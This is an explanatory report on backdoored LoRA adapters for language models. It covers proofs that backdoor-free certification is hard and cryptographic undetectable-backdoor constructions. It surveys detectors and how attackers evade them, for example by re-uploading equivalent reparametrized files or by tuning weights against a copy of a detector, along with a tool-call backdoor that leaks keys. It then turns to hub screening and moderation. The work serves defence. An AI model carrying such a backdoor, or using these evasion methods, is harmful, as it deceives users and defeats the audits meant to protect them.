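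No known general method can prove from the weights of an adapter and its base model that the adapter adds no trigger. Some adapters are trivial to certify, though. If every entry of B is zero, for example, then sBA is zero and the adapted model is identical to the base model.

The weights do contain the necessary information. A language model reads a limited number of tokens (pieces of text) from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite. An unlimited computer could run them all, and someone could then decide which answers were unacceptable. Real computers can't do this, and researchers have proved only some of what people suspect about faster methods:

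| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| No efficient method can decide correctly, for every possible neural network, whether a trigger exists | Proved, assuming P ≠ NP |
| For some special kinds of model, no efficient method can tell backdoored models from clean ones, even with the weights | Proved, under cryptographic assumptions |
| No efficient method can certify ordinary LoRA adapters for language models | Unsolved, though nobody has such a method |

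### Many files with the same behavior

The numbers in an adapter file are a poor guide to what the adapter does. If G is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, then

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

Doubling every entry of an adapter's matrix B and halving every entry of its matrix A leaves the product BA unchanged, so the model gives the same answers. But nearly every number in the file changes, and so does the file's hash. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) describes these versions as functionally equivalent. There are endlessly many such pairs of matrices, so someone can keep re-uploading a blocked adapter in forms that a list of hashes would miss.

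*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this disguise by converting every version of an update into the same form, using two standard matrix calculations, QR decomposition and singular value decomposition. A hub could use this form to recognize a disguised copy of an adapter it had already blocked.

The standard form can also help predict what an adapter can do. Han and colleagues trained a program on the standard forms of adapters for Llama 3.2 3B and had it predict other adapters' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its predictions had a 0.99 correlation with the actual scores. The program did much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in an adapter's training data. Weights can therefore be informative even though many files are equivalent. But an average score is easier to predict than a rare exception, and a backdoor with an uncommon trigger barely affects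 the average. The cooking adapter's standard form therefore identifies its update but doesn't show what the model will write about a lighthouse.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose that an adapter misbehaves on a fraction p of the prompts from some source, such as a large collection of real cooking questions. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all get acceptable answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

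With n = 10,000, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. A tester who sees 10,000 acceptable answers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent, provided they would have recognized a failure.

This result applies only to prompts from the same source. If one cooking question in a million mentions a lighthouse, the backdoor's failure rate is 0.0001 percent, and 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the trigger is a secret phrase that never occurs in ordinary questions, the failure rate is practically zero, and the test result is accurate but doesn't cover the attacker's own prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that buys a loan-approval program. The bank can measure the program's accuracy on typical customers, but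 random spot checks will miss rare inputs that an attacker has prepared.

A tester could instead try every possible trigger, which is practical only for very short ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, putting each token into one prompt would take about 28 hours at one second per answer. Trying every sequence of two tokens would take more than 300 years on the same processor. The number of eight-token sequences is

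100,000⁸ = 10⁴⁰

At a billion prompts per second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10²³ years.

A real backdoor may be easier to set off than this calculation suggests. Lelle's trigger was a reference to one RFC document, but references to other RFC documents also set off the backdoor. Even if 10²⁰ sequences set off a backdoor, a random guess would still have only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being one of them.

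Someone with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the output and use the results to choose the next prompt to try, instead of guessing at random. This can work well if the results give clues to the trigger, so whether anyone can certify that no trigger exists depends partly on whether an attacker can avoid leaving such clues.

### Hardness in the worst case

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a network has a trigger. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative number and leave a positive number unchanged. The question has the form:

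Is there a trigger t such that, for every input x, adding t produces the attacker's output?

Deciding whether a trigger exists is difficult because there are many possible triggers, and checking even one requires reasoning about every input. Wurm proved that the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which means that it is as hard as any problem in that class. The class includes all of NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method that was right about every network would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false. Existing verifiers can sometimes prove that no small change to an input alters a network's output. Wurm's result also implies that no efficient procedure can find triggers in general by calling such a verifier a manageable number of times, unless another widely held belief about these classes is false.

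Ruling out a trigger would be difficult even with a perfect description of the clean model. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) proves that checking whether a ReLU network matches a given function on every input is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical problem and proves that no detector can work universally without assumptions about the attacker, except when the number of possible values is very small.

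These theorems are about methods that must always work, so they do not show that a typical adapter is hard to check. Wurm points out that easy cases may exist, and Pichler and colleagues note that detectors have succeeded in specific situations.

### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

Goldwasser and colleagues went further in 2022 by describing backdoors that are hard to detect in typical models of a certain kind, not just in the worst case. They studied classifiers, which choose a label such as "approve" or "refuse". Their most general construction adds a digital signature check to a classifier h. The altered classifier h′ treats part of its input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature σ:

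h′(m, σ) = the attacker's chosen answer, if Verify(K, m, σ) = valid

h′(m, σ) = h(m, σ), otherwise

The model contains only the public key K. An attacker with the secret key k can sign a message and control the answer, perhaps by changing the last digits of a loan amount. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to do this, so in practice they always get the original classifier's answer.

Whether this backdoor is "undetectable" depends on what the auditor can see. In the black-box setting, according to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the auditor can only ask questions and read the answers. In the white-box setting, the auditor also has every weight and the training data. Let D be any auditing program that runs in a reasonable time. A backdoor is undetectable in either setting if D's chance of approving a model is almost the same for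 clean and backdoored ones:

|Pr[D approves a clean model] − Pr[D approves a backdoored model]| ≤ ε

Here ε is a very small number. The signature construction meets this standard in the black-box setting for any classifier, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. An auditor who can read the weights may notice the signature check and reject the model, but still can't find an input that passes the check.

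Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for much narrower types of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer of random features, each of which has the form cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). Here x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, b is a random shift, and ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The attacker picks a secret vector ω and generates every g so that ⟨g, ω⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding ω to the input then shifts each cosine by half a turn:

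cos(2π(⟨g, x + ω⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Every feature changes sign, so the classifier's answer reverses. To tell the altered lists from ordinary random ones, someone without ω would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar result holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights, assuming it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

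For these models, undetectability rules out a useful certificate. Suppose a certifier approves a fraction c of the clean models. By the definition above, it must also approve at least c − ε of the backdoored ones. A certifier that never approves a backdoored model can therefore approve at most a fraction ε of the clean ones, so it must refuse nearly every honest publisher. Proof that the publisher used the right data and training program wouldn't help either, because the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

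An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily powerful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the random-feature construction, someone without the attacker's secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's inputs do.

### Language models and newer constructions

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that an efficient auditor can't tell apart any two that have the same size and behavior. The attacker converts a trained model into a circuit of logic gates, adds a trigger check, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network.

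The check uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that turns a short seed into a longer string that looks random. The model applies this function to part of the input and compares the result with a stored string. If the attacker generated the stored string from a secret seed, that seed is the trigger. If the stored string is truly random, almost certainly no seed produces it, so the check never succeeds and the model behaves as if it had no check. An auditor can't tell the two kinds of strings apart, and the scrambling makes a model whose check can't succeed look like one with no check.

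For a language model, the attacker also has to hide the seed in an ordinary-looking prompt, perhaps as a pattern of typing mistakes. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable method exists. Their proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has also been obfuscated, which would be unusual on a hub. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as too inefficient for practical use.

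According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network that most language models use, in 2024. No efficient auditor can make the hidden behavior appear, even with the weights. But the construction isn't fully undetectable to someone who has the weights, so an auditor might still discover that the model contains something suspicious.

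Three papers from 2026 studied models closer to those people use, though their main examples are image models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to some columns of a trained classifier's matrices and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the backdoor worked in 93.5 to 99.6 percent of cases, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Across all their experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

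Choudhary and colleagues prove that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from the original with noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that this comparison assumes too much, because ordinary training wouldn't produce such a noisy model. Their own method alters a single layer of an image classifier without adding noise. They conjecture that the change is undetectable but don't prove it.

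Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for models whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell the backdoored models they construct from honest ones. The backdoor lets the attacker produce pairs of different inputs that get almost the same output. Honest models of this kind also have such pairs, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. A certificate that no such pair exists would therefore be false even for an honest model. The risk to a user depends on whether anyone knows such a pair.

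### Would these backdoors fit in an adapter?

A LoRA adapter can only make low-rank changes to existing matrices, so it can't add new units or layers. This excludes some of the constructions and leaves others uncertain:

| Construction | What the attacker changes | Fit in a LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Adds a signature check beside the model | Unknown; the attacker would have to build the check from existing units |
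| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random layer of a very simple network | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The whole network | No |
| Draguns and colleagues | Builds cryptographic functions into a transformer | Unknown at low rank |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Some columns in several matrices | Yes, if the columns are few enough |
| Eggen and colleagues | One matrix, mainly along a secret direction | Yes, in a simplified form |
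| Bogdanov and colleagues | A fixed random first layer | No |

These are judgments about the size and form of the changes, because nobody seems to have published any of the constructions as a LoRA adapter. A change to eight columns has rank 8 at most, so a rank-8 adapter could store the pattern and noise that Choudhary and colleagues use. But the proof would then compare this adapter with one that an honest publisher had added random noise to for no reason, and a hub could reject both.

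The method of Eggen and colleagues strengthens one secret direction in a matrix. A simplified version would be a rank-1 update, like Han and Takahashi's adapter for strengthening refusals but with a different direction. However, Eggen and colleagues only studied cases where the auditor has no clean model for comparison. An adapter's user has the base model, and the adapter file contains only the change, so the conjecture doesn't apply.

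Some LoRA training methods keep the matrix A fixed at its random starting values, so A resembles the compressing layer that Bogdanov and colleagues require. But the input also passes through the original weight matrix W, so the model can still respond to a difference between two prompts even if A removes that difference.

None of these theorems proves that backdoors in ordinary language-model adapters are undetectable. The low rank limits what an attacker can do and might one day make certification easier, but the adapter is still not simple to analyze because it relies on abilities the base model already has. The base model can already recognize the word "lighthouse", so the adapter only has to connect that recognition to a sentence about cinnamon. A certifier would have to understand what both the base model and the adapter contribute.

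### The argument and its objections

The case against certifying an adapter by inspecting its weights can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A certificate that no trigger exists must cover every prompt the model could receive.
2. Tests can cover only a tiny share of those prompts, and an attacker can choose a trigger outside that share.
3. A certificate must therefore come from reasoning about the weights of the adapter and the base model.
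4. Nobody has a method of reasoning that covers every possible trigger in a language model of ordinary size.
5. Nobody can therefore certify an ordinary adapter at present.

Only the fourth premise is likely to change with new research. Cryptography supports the stronger conclusion that no efficient method can exist, but only for certain kinds of model. The argument here doesn't depend on it.

Real attackers probably won't use elaborate cryptography. The researchers who built backdoored adapters mostly trained them on poisoned examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect poisoning to leave traces that a detector can find. This is a good reason to use detectors and treat their results as evidence. But it relies on a prediction about what attackers will do, and a certificate that no trigger exists must hold even against an attacker who has studied the detector.

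Researchers can already verify that some networks have no trigger of a specified kind. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a method that can prove that no trigger of a given shape makes an image classifier assign a given label to every image in a chosen set. The method can also give statistical assurance that no such trigger succeeds more often than a chosen rate. In both cases, the user must specify the trigger's shape and the harmful label in advance. For the cooking adapter, this would mean specifying the length and position of the trigger phrase and describing every unacceptable answer. The method would also have to work on a model with billions of weights.

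A user might not need proof that no trigger exists if software could recognize a trigger when it arrived. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker alters a function so that it gives a wrong answer on a randomly chosen input but almost never elsewhere, and the defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. The defender can win efficiently if the function belongs to a class that a program could learn efficiently from examples. Small decision trees are also defensible, at least when all inputs are equally likely. But the paper proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for general circuits of manageable size. A language model is probably more like a general circuit than a small decision tree.

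### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at a fixed limit, but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results:

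(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

Each of the three steps uses randomized numbers, so a problem that affects only particular values of x and y is unlikely to matter. The user repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common answer. The 2024 paper extends this idea to models whose correct answers closely follow certain mathematical rules, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. For these tasks, the method provably limits or removes the effect of a backdoor, whatever the attacker did to the model.

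Cooking advice has no known structure of this kind, so nobody knows how to divide a question about a picnic by a lighthouse into random questions and combine the answers into good advice. A program could reword each prompt before it reaches the model, which might break up a secret phrase. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest correcting typing mistakes for this purpose, but they expect attackers to find ways around such defenses. Rewording also wouldn't remove an ordinary topic such as lighthouses without changing the user's question.

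Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some models more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how an attacker could make a whole network resist further training by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and training has no basis for adjusting any weight. A LoRA adapter is too small to hold three copies of the model, but its publisher could instead upload a full model built this way.

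If an adapter is kept separate, users can always remove all the triggers it added by no longer loading it, because W is unchanged. They also lose the cooking advice, but they can train a replacement on examples they trust. Someone who has already merged the adapter has to go back to a clean copy of the base model.

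## How well backdoored adapters can be detected

Users can remove an adapter's backdoor by deleting the adapter, but they first need a reason to suspect it. Researchers have built detectors for this. Some examine only the adapter's weights, while others prompt the adapted model, try to recover the trigger, or measure the model's internal activity. Most did very well in their makers' tests, but those tests were small, and many used backdoors similar to those the detector was set up to find.

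### Reading the weights

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. They made 13,300 adapters, some clean and some backdoored, for seven base models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each adapter, the detector computes the weight update BA for two matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama 2 7B this gives about a billion numbers, which the network uses to classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

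When the detector had trained on the same kind of attack, it classified 98 to 100 percent of new adapters correctly. It did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tried four kinds of trigger on adapters that sort news stories by topic:

| Trigger in the tested adapters | Trained on the same kind | Trained on one other kind | Trained on all three other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inserted sentence | 98% | 50–61% | 93% |
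| A rare word | 100% | 50–57% | 90% |
| A certain sentence structure | 99% | 50–54% | 91% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 50–95% | 95% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The encouraging results in the last column come from an improved version that averages several trained networks. But all four attacks targeted the same news-sorting task, so a hub should expect lower figures for a really different type of backdoor. In experiments for their survey, Li and colleagues found that defenses designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

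Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a private copy of the detector and adjusts a backdoored adapter's weights until the copy accepts it. One such method gave these results on movie-review adapters:

| Size of the adjustments | Adapters that escaped detection | Average backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Small | 16% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
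| Medium | 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| Large | 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades detection loses a good deal of performance. With this method, though, only the backdoor became less effective. Its standard deviation in the last row is 48 points, close to the largest possible for such an average. If that figure describes differences between adapters, some kept a nearly perfect backdoor while others lost theirs, so an attacker could make several and publish one that still works.

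Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a much simpler detector. An update of rank r acts along r directions, and its singular values σ₁ to σᵣ give the strength of each, from strongest to weakest. The researchers expected a backdoor that links one trigger to one response to put much of its strength into a single direction, which the following ratio measures:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

They add four other measurements: the strongest value itself, the overall size of the update, how evenly the strength is spread, and how extreme the individual entries are. They take all five measurements for four matrices in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turns these into a score.

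For each of three base models with two to three billion weights, the researchers set up the detector with 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all of them correctly. However, the backdoored adapters used the same two triggers in setup and testing, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the study doesn't show how well the detector works on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers also assumed that attackers wouldn't try to evade the detector.

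Lelle found a different sign of tampering in backdoored prompt-injection detectors. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the size of the update varied more from matrix to matrix in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of four clean ones. Measures of concentration similar to E did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with overall size the weakest of their five measurements. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so the disagreement suggests that backdoors don't all change the weights in the same way.

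Lelle's statistic also failed on the larger Qwen2.5 7B. Random differences in the adapters' starting values affected it more than the poisoned examples did. The best of 19 statistics caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones.

### Probing the adapted model

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter. It takes prompts that the adapter should call malicious and puts each of 21 opening phrases in front of them, such as references to technical standards, claims of authority and random rare words. For each phrase p it records rₚ, the share of malicious prompts that the adapter now calls harmless. It then calculates two numbers:

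mean = average of all rₚ

gap = largest rₚ − mean

A large gap means that one phrase has an unusual effect, as with a narrow backdoor, while a high mean indicates that many phrases do. Lelle set the thresholds just high enough that none of the four clean adapters was flagged.

When the list included references to other RFC documents but not the RFC trigger itself, either number was enough to identify all 30 poisoned adapters. Without any RFC references, the gap detected 25 and the mean 26. All the missed adapters were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor. The same thresholds worked in small trials on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, so this method is easier to move between models than the weight statistic.

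The result depends on having a phrase close enough to the trigger. Lelle trained other adapters to respond to a made-up administrator's code, and none of the unrelated phrases activated them, so the gap revealed nothing. Backdoors often respond to more inputs than their makers intended, which helps the tester. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses in each kind of attack it tested.

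The method is also harder to use on an adapter without a fixed set of right answers, such as the cooking adapter. Even reading every answer may not reveal a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, describes a backdoor that, when the system date is 2026, sends passwords or access keys to an attacker without changing the reply the user sees. A tester would have to inspect the model's tool calls to find it.

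### Recovering the trigger

A more ambitious approach is to make the model reveal its own trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template and nothing else. The model then tends to produce fragments of its training data, and a backdoored model often repeats the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
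2. It searches this text for pieces that could be triggers.
3. It inserts each candidate into ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a backdoor. One is that the model attends to the candidate almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's choice of next word becomes much less random, because it is about to give a fixed response.

The scanner outputs a ranked list of likely triggers. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need an exact match. The company tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, some of them fine-tuned with LoRA. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure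 code, where the output varies, and it recovered a working trigger for most of them.

The scanner relies on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. The accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), finds that such memorization is common, but it may be less common when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and found only weak evidence of memorization. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the meaning of a trigger from the harmful action it causes. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

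### Comparing internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorization. They take a model they believe to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behavior without its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a prompt x and add up the disagreement over all layers:

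score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h, h′))

Here h and h′ are the lists of numbers that represent the prompt in the suspect and the imitation at a given layer. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the score is near zero when they closely agree. An auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts for clues.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts didn't express the obsession that triggers the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary ones. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts, which help little when the trigger is a meaningless string. The researchers manually added a few groups close to the triggers. The four backdoors they trained themselves changed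 every weight in the model, which LoRA does not do.

When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own detector, the Harry Potter backdoor became less reliable. In one version it worked 48 percent of the time, and the group that revealed it fell from 1st to 31st place. In another it worked 13 percent of the time, and the group fell to 86th. They consider the evasion a failure, but an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time if an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

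Other internal measurements work best when the input contains the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple weighted sum of a model's internal numbers separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, even though the researchers had not used the trigger to fit it. This method could protect a model in use by blocking suspicious prompts, but a hub checking an upload would still need to supply the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may not hold in another model family or against an attacker who trains against it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with one and eight billion weights, but the comparison used triggers the researchers already knew.

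### Rare backdoors and false alarms

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hub has 200,000 adapters, 20 of them backdoored. A detector that catches 95 percent of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean ones would flag 19 backdoored adapters and about 4,000 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
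|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Clean | about 4,000 | about 195,980 | 199,980 |

The chance that a flagged adapter is really backdoored is

19 / (19 + 4,000) ≈ 0.5 percent

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alerts to be correct. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector meets that rate, testers would have to run it on about 31,500 clean adapters without a single false alarm.

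The published tests are much smaller than this. The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues flagged none of 50 clean adapters for each base model, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 5.8 percent. Microsoft's result on 13 clean models is consistent with a rate as high as 21 percent. Lelle chose thresholds that cleared all four clean adapters, and a fifth from the same source would have a 1 in 5 chance of scoring higher than those four. In all three weight studies, the researchers trained the clean adapters themselves. Strangers' adapters vary more in their data, settings and quality, so they would probably cause more false alarms.

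A firm screening 50 adapters is in a better position. At the same invented rates, it should expect about one false alarm. The flagged adapter is still very probably clean, but the firm can choose another, which takes much less work than investigating it. The firm also knows what the adapter is for, so it can write probes for its own task and decide what counts as a wrong answer. It also has time to run a slow test, such as the one by Haselhorst and colleagues, on its few finalists.

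An alert is also more likely to be correct if someone has a reason to target the firm. If 1 in 100 of its candidates were backdoored instead of 1 in 10,000, that likelihood would rise from 0.5 to 32 percent.

### What a hub could run at upload

| Method | Work for each adapter | Runs a model? | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle's weight statistic | Under one second on an ordinary processor | No | A score |
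| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | A short calculation on four matrices | No | A score |
| Sun and colleagues | A neural network reads about a billion numbers | No | A verdict |
| Lelle's probes | About 1,260 one-word answers | Yes | Phrases that changed the answers |
| Microsoft's scanner | Text generation and scoring | Yes | Possible triggers |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A short fine-tuning run | Yes | Prompts to read |

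A hub could calculate Lelle's weight statistic for all 200,000 adapters in about 56 hours on one processor. If each answer took one second and computing cost $2 an hour, the probes would cost about $140,000. If the fine-tuning run took an hour per adapter at the same price, the method by Haselhorst and colleagues would cost $400,000. Hugging Face could afford any of the three methods.

Setting up the detectors would be harder. The weight-based methods don't run the base model, but each needs labeled examples for every base model it covers. Sun and colleagues reached 97 percent accuracy with 100 training adapters, so a hub could manage this for the dozen most popular models, but adapters for obscure models would go unchecked. Lelle's weight thresholds also changed with the adapter's rank, though the hub can read the rank from the settings file. Methods that run the adapter need the right base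 model, and uploaders don't always name it correctly.

Behavioral tests are easiest to set up for adapters that sort text into fixed categories. For chat adapters, a hub could look for answers that hardly any adapter should give, such as an unrequested download command. This check would still miss a biased opinion or a recommendation for cinnamon.

Reviewing 4,000 alerts at two hours each would then occupy more than four people for a year. A score from a weight-based detector would give reviewers almost no help, because they can't confirm a backdoor without finding its trigger. A possible trigger from Microsoft's scanner is much more useful, since a reviewer can type it in and check how the model responds.

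The hub could therefore use a fast weight test to choose which adapters to run through a slower one. Suppose the slower test caught 88 percent of the backdoored adapters that reached it and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the clean ones. If its errors were unrelated to those of the weight test, about 17 real alerts and 80 false ones would remain, which a small team could handle. The errors may well be related, though, since Lelle found a correlation of 0.74 between the weight and probe scores.

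### A "passed" badge

The best argument for screening is that it makes attacks harder, even though it can't certify that an adapter is safe. Existing detectors can catch backdoors made by simply training on poisoned examples. Attackers who want to avoid detection need more skill, and in the published tests their backdoors usually became less reliable. A hub can also rescan old uploads when a better detector appears, which may catch backdoors it missed earlier.

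The argument against a badge is that users would read more into it than the test supports. Someone choosing a medical adapter could take "passed" to mean that an expert had checked its medical answers. At the invented rates, passing would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 196,000, but this assumes that attackers don't adapt. If all 20 backdoored adapters used the evasion method that escaped PEFTGuard every time, all 20 could display the badge, which would help them attract downloads. An attacker could also upload different versions from new accounts until one passed. For similar reasons, Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating their detector as a safety certificate.

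These arguments conflict more over the badge than over the screening. A hub could run the detectors, review the alerts and remove confirmed backdoors without giving every other adapter a badge. It could also keep exact scores private so attackers learn less from each attempt. If the hub publishes results, it should list the test, the date, the base model and the adapter's hash with each one, and state that the test found no known pattern. Users could then see that the result doesn't cover new kinds of backdoor, other base models or combinations with other adapters.

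## Content rules and takedowns on Hugging Face and Civitai

Once a reviewer has confirmed that an adapter has a backdoor, the hub can remove it under its content rules. Moderators mostly apply these rules to adapters whose effect is known, where the dispute is about whether the hub should offer them. An uploader who states a harmful purpose in a file's name or description gives moderators enough evidence for a takedown, though they don't always act. The rules are much less useful against concealed behavior, and a takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

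### Judging a model by its purpose

A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule. An adapter can produce any number of pictures or answers, but a moderator who opens the file sees only matrices. Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* that models are hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. A model contains content if it has memorized parts of its training data, so hosting a model that readily recites an illegal text is much like hosting the text. A model is also a tool that one person can use to study hate speech and another to harass someone. Both may run it on their own computers, where the hub can't see them.

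Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds on which a hub can judge such a tool, and compare each to a legal standard:

| Ground | What the moderator asks | Where the evidence comes from | Legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What did the uploader make it for? | Title, description, model card | Intent |
| Actual misuse | Has anyone caused harm with it? | Complaints, news reports, monitoring outside the hub | Knowledge |
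| Potential use | What could someone do with it? | Tests and expert judgment | Strict liability |

Intended use is the easiest to judge, since a moderator can read a description in a minute. But the uploader wrote the description, so a moderator who relies on it is trusting the uploader's account, just like a user who relies on a model card.

### Hugging Face's rules and enforcement

Hugging Face wrote much of its policy after a controversy in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained the language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right hate. He used the new model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the board, then published the model on Hugging Face. A student who tried it four times with harmless tweets got a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

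The company had no rules for such a case. Three days after the upload, chief executive Clément Delangue criticized the experiment but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and the site disabled the version visitors could try in a browser. Staff eventually blocked access completely. One employee explained that they had found no license or access restriction that would limit the model to research. A user objected that "a model is a tool", which is true, but Kilcher had openly described the training data and already demonstrated the misuse, which is clearer evidence than moderators usually have.

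Hugging Face's August 2022 rules set guidelines for comments, but for models they only invited discussion. In June 2023 the company replaced them with a single list of rules covering both comments and models. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (Hugging Face, 2023) explained that models need more analysis than static content and made consent a core value, including people's consent to how others represent them.

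The current policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 21, 2026. The policy bans all sexual content involving minors and sexual content created without the consent of the people it shows. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, it also bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Clear violations are subject to "immediate action".

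Most of these rules depend on what someone designed or created a model for, but one also covers potential use. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimize the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can also act on risks outside its list if new developments in AI create them, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*.

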